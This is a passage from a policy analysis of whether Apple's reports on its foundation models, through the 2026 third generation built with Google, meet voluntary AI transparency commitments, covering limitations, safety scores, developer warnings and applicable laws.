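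Apple clearly passes on limitations by the study's standards, because the sentence about chatbots concerns its own model and tells readers something they can act on. That sentence applies only to the phone model, though. For the server model, which is more likely to be in scope, Apple says little except that larger models do better. It mentions "hallucinations" (invented statements) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a text) only as risks of foundation models in general. Apple did not publish an error rate for summaries, although the false news summaries of the previous winter gave it good reason to.

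Apple does the same with a newer feature, which creates a calendar event from a photograph of a flyer. It collected photographs of flyers taken in different settings and from different angles, and checked whether the model extracted the right date and place. Apple doesn't report how often the model succeeded.

The safety chapter also omits scores. Apple reorganised its list of sensitive content from 12 categories and 51 subcategories into 6 categories and 58 subcategories. It tested its models on this material with human and automatic grading, and compared them with other companies' models. So Apple has scores much like those it published in 2024, but chose not to include them. That weakens the argument that Apple deserves the point for safety evaluations, because in 2024 it could at least say that it had reported the tests it ran.

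The 2025 report improves most on testing across languages and regions, though mainly on testing for quality. Graders checked whether an answer would sound native to a local user. For example, a model answering a sports question from Britain should write "football", not "soccer". Apple gives separate results for American English, English elsewhere and a group of other languages. For safety, it translated and generated test prompts, had native speakers refine them, and had red-teamers look for problems specific to each region. When they find one, Apple may add a term to a list for special handling, so that a slur, for example, triggers a warning in the writing tools. Apple doesn't report whether the models are less safe in, for example, Korean than in English.

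A lenient marker might give Apple the mark for societal risks, raising its score to 5 out of 7, because the pledge requires only a "discussion" of them. Apple lists "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes" in its safety taxonomy and describes building datasets to reduce culture-specific bias. But it doesn't name any stereotype that its models reproduce or any group that they treat worse.

The AI Forensics test of ethnic bias in summaries is direct evidence on this point. The group used the Foundation Models framework, which lets other companies' apps use Apple's models. Apple introduced it in June 2025, so the results must concern the 2025 model or a later one.

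### Warnings for developers

Apple's clearest statements about what its phone model does badly are in its material for app developers. In a 2025 video session, Apple told developers not to use the model as a calculator, ask it for code, or rely on it for facts without checking them. It also warned that the model has no information about events after its training. This is the earliest such guidance found in searches. The framework dates from the same year, so Wang and colleagues could not have credited Apple for this guidance.

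A written guide from Apple now lists three "capabilities to avoid": basic maths, code and logical reasoning. A developer's blog post, *Foundation Models Use Cases*, reproduces the list with Apple's examples. The maths example is "How many b's are there in bagel?", and the reasoning example is working out which direction Texas is for someone at Apple's headquarters facing Canada. It is unclear when Apple first published the list. In a related guide, Apple tells developers that prompts for the phone model need to be short, while a frontier model could take a full document.

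The warning about maths contrasts with the 2025 report, where Apple presents the phone model's 74.9 on MGSM as a strength. Both can be fair, since the score compares well with those of some models of similar size but also means that the model got about a quarter of the school maths problems wrong. A report of the kind the pledge describes would put the score and the warning together, but Apple published them in separate places for different readers.

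Apple also has rules, called the Acceptable Use Requirements, about what apps may do with the model. The earliest dated mention that searches found is in Apple's (2025) developer licence agreement of 8 October, which lets developers fine-tune the model only for purposes the requirements permit. A clause reprinted in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* also obliges developers to follow the requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails" to support them. Apple changed these terms again in 2026, gathering its AI rules into a new subsection of the agreement, according to AppleMagazine.

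Whether this counts as public reporting depends on who the reports are for. Anyone can read Apple's guides, and Wang and colleagues accepted other companies' usage policies and terms of service as evidence. By that standard, Apple earns the point for reporting inappropriate uses because it lists capabilities to avoid.

This guidance for developers does less to serve the pledge's purpose of informing the people who use AI. Someone who asks an iPhone to check a restaurant bill has no reason to read a programming guide, and a developer who has read it may never pass the warning on. The guidance is also easy to miss. In August 2026, Apple's main documentation page, *Foundation Models*, listed what on-device models do well and advised developers to use a server model for harder reasoning, but did not mention the Acceptable Use Requirements. In June, a developer had asked Apple for basic facts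 about the new on-device models, such as how much text they can handle at once, in a post titled *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*. The post suggests that this information was hard to find, though it doesn't prove that it was missing.

Apple has one document for everyone who uses these features, the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms. The terms cover usage limits, "unreasonable use", age restrictions and enforcement. People accept them by using the features, so they are the natural place for a short warning about maths or medical advice.

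### The third generation

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced five new models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, like its predecessors. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time and keeps the rest in the device's storage, so it fits in an ordinary amount of memory. The other three run on servers: AFM 3 Cloud for general work, an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro for the hardest tasks.

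Apple's main evidence of progress comes from human graders who compared the new models' answers with those of the old models. The last column shows the remaining comparisons, in which graders preferred neither answer.

| Test | New model preferred | Older system preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
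| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

The server model's text answers improved greatly, but the article compares Apple's new models only with other Apple systems. Apple dropped the rival models and public benchmarks it used in 2024 and 2025, so readers can see that the new models are better than last year's but not how good they are.

Some of the figures are also hard to compare. For AFM 3 Core's understanding of images, Apple reports that people preferred the new model "more than 61 percent of the time", but this excludes cases where they had no preference. AFM 3 Cloud's 64.7% for text includes those cases and would be 88% without them. For Cloud Pro, Apple gives only relative gains over AFM 3 Cloud, such as roughly 10% in overall satisfaction with text answers, without the scores behind them.

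Apple's graders also rated answers for truthfulness, the measure most relevant to the false news summaries, but Apple publishes no separate result for it.

In a short passage on responsible AI, Apple repeats its four principles and mentions safety training in several languages, separate guardrail models, and red-teaming with native speakers. It says its latest models "show significant progress" in following the principles but gives no number or example. It also gives no safety results for the image model, although it advertises the model's photorealism, which makes convincing fakes an obvious risk to discuss.

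Based on the article alone, Apple would pass two of the seven indicators, capabilities and appropriate uses. Including its developer guide would add limitations and inappropriate uses, for a total of four, the same as in 2025. Those two extra points would be based only on warnings about on-device models, while the strongest models run on servers.

Apple could reasonably reply that the article was only a preview. In it, Apple described the models during testing, said it would keep improving them, and promised more details, "including updated evaluations and benchmarks", in a technical report "later this summer". In 2024 the full report came out seven weeks after the June article, and in 2025 it came out in mid-July. Searches in December 2026 found no report on the third generation, though one may exist.

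An independent account also suggests that Apple had not published it. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) examined Core Advanced on a Mac and wrote on 25 October that Apple had not published a model card for it. He relied on the June article and the developer guide for Apple's description of the model, and cited the 2025 report for the previous generation. He then compiled his own model card from Apple's statements and his measurements.

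By then the argument that Core Advanced was only a preview no longer applied, because Apple had released the model to the public with macOS 27. The pledge sets no deadline, but it applies to public releases. A report that arrives months after release is of little use to people deciding what to trust the model with.

In Simon's maths test, Core Advanced came last of four models, which supports Apple's advice to avoid maths. This was one person's test on one laptop, so it is weak evidence of the size of the gap. Simon also found two small safety models running in their own process, and their names suggest that they screen text and images before the main model answers. Apple's June article mentions guardrail models but doesn't report how often they miss harmful content or block harmless content.

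### Who reports on a model built with Google?

Apple has not explained how it and Google divided the work. heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* describes the new models as combining Apple's own technology with Google's Gemini models. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none", and reports that Apple uses none of the Gemini models Google deploys.

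These accounts are compatible if the companies used Gemini technology to make new models for Apple. The one visible link Simon found is that Core Advanced splits text into tokens with the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. The match shows that the models share parts, but not which company did which training.

The duty to report should fall on Apple, although Google also signed the White House commitments and each company could in theory leave the report to the other. The pledge concerns public releases, and Apple released these models under its own name, in its own products. Apple also decides which features use them and what guardrails they have. An iPhone owner couldn't learn from a Google report on Gemini how often Apple's summaries go wrong, and Federighi's statement makes it harder for Apple to point to Google's reports as a substitute.

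Apple could still reuse Google's test results. For example, if Google tested whether a shared base model could help someone make biological weapons, Apple could publish that result and add its own tests of the finished product. Apple would have to state which parts the models share, which the June article doesn't do.

The partnership also affects privacy, the subject on which Apple publishes most. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, and Apple promises the same protection there as on its own servers. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) reviewed the public privacy documentation for Apple's models and servers and for Google and Microsoft products. On a scale from 0 to 3, Apple, like the others, reached only level 1 for limiting the data a feature can draw on and for keeping information from different parts of a person's life separate. Chung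 and Badhe both work for Google. They did not test the products, so the low scores mean that the companies had published little detailed evidence.

### Does any law now require these disclosures?

Two laws overlap with the pledge, but neither clearly obliges Apple to publish everything it promised.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and it probably covers Apple's. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Only that summary has to be public. Apple could therefore comply without telling its users anything about bias, red-teaming or unsuitable uses.

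California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the pledge. It requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. But the act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

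Apple's 2025 server model almost certainly falls below that threshold. Apple trained it on 13.4 trillion tokens and compares its size to Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-seventieth of the threshold. Apple has not published the figures needed to repeat this calculation for Cloud Pro, its most capable model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Californian law applies to it.
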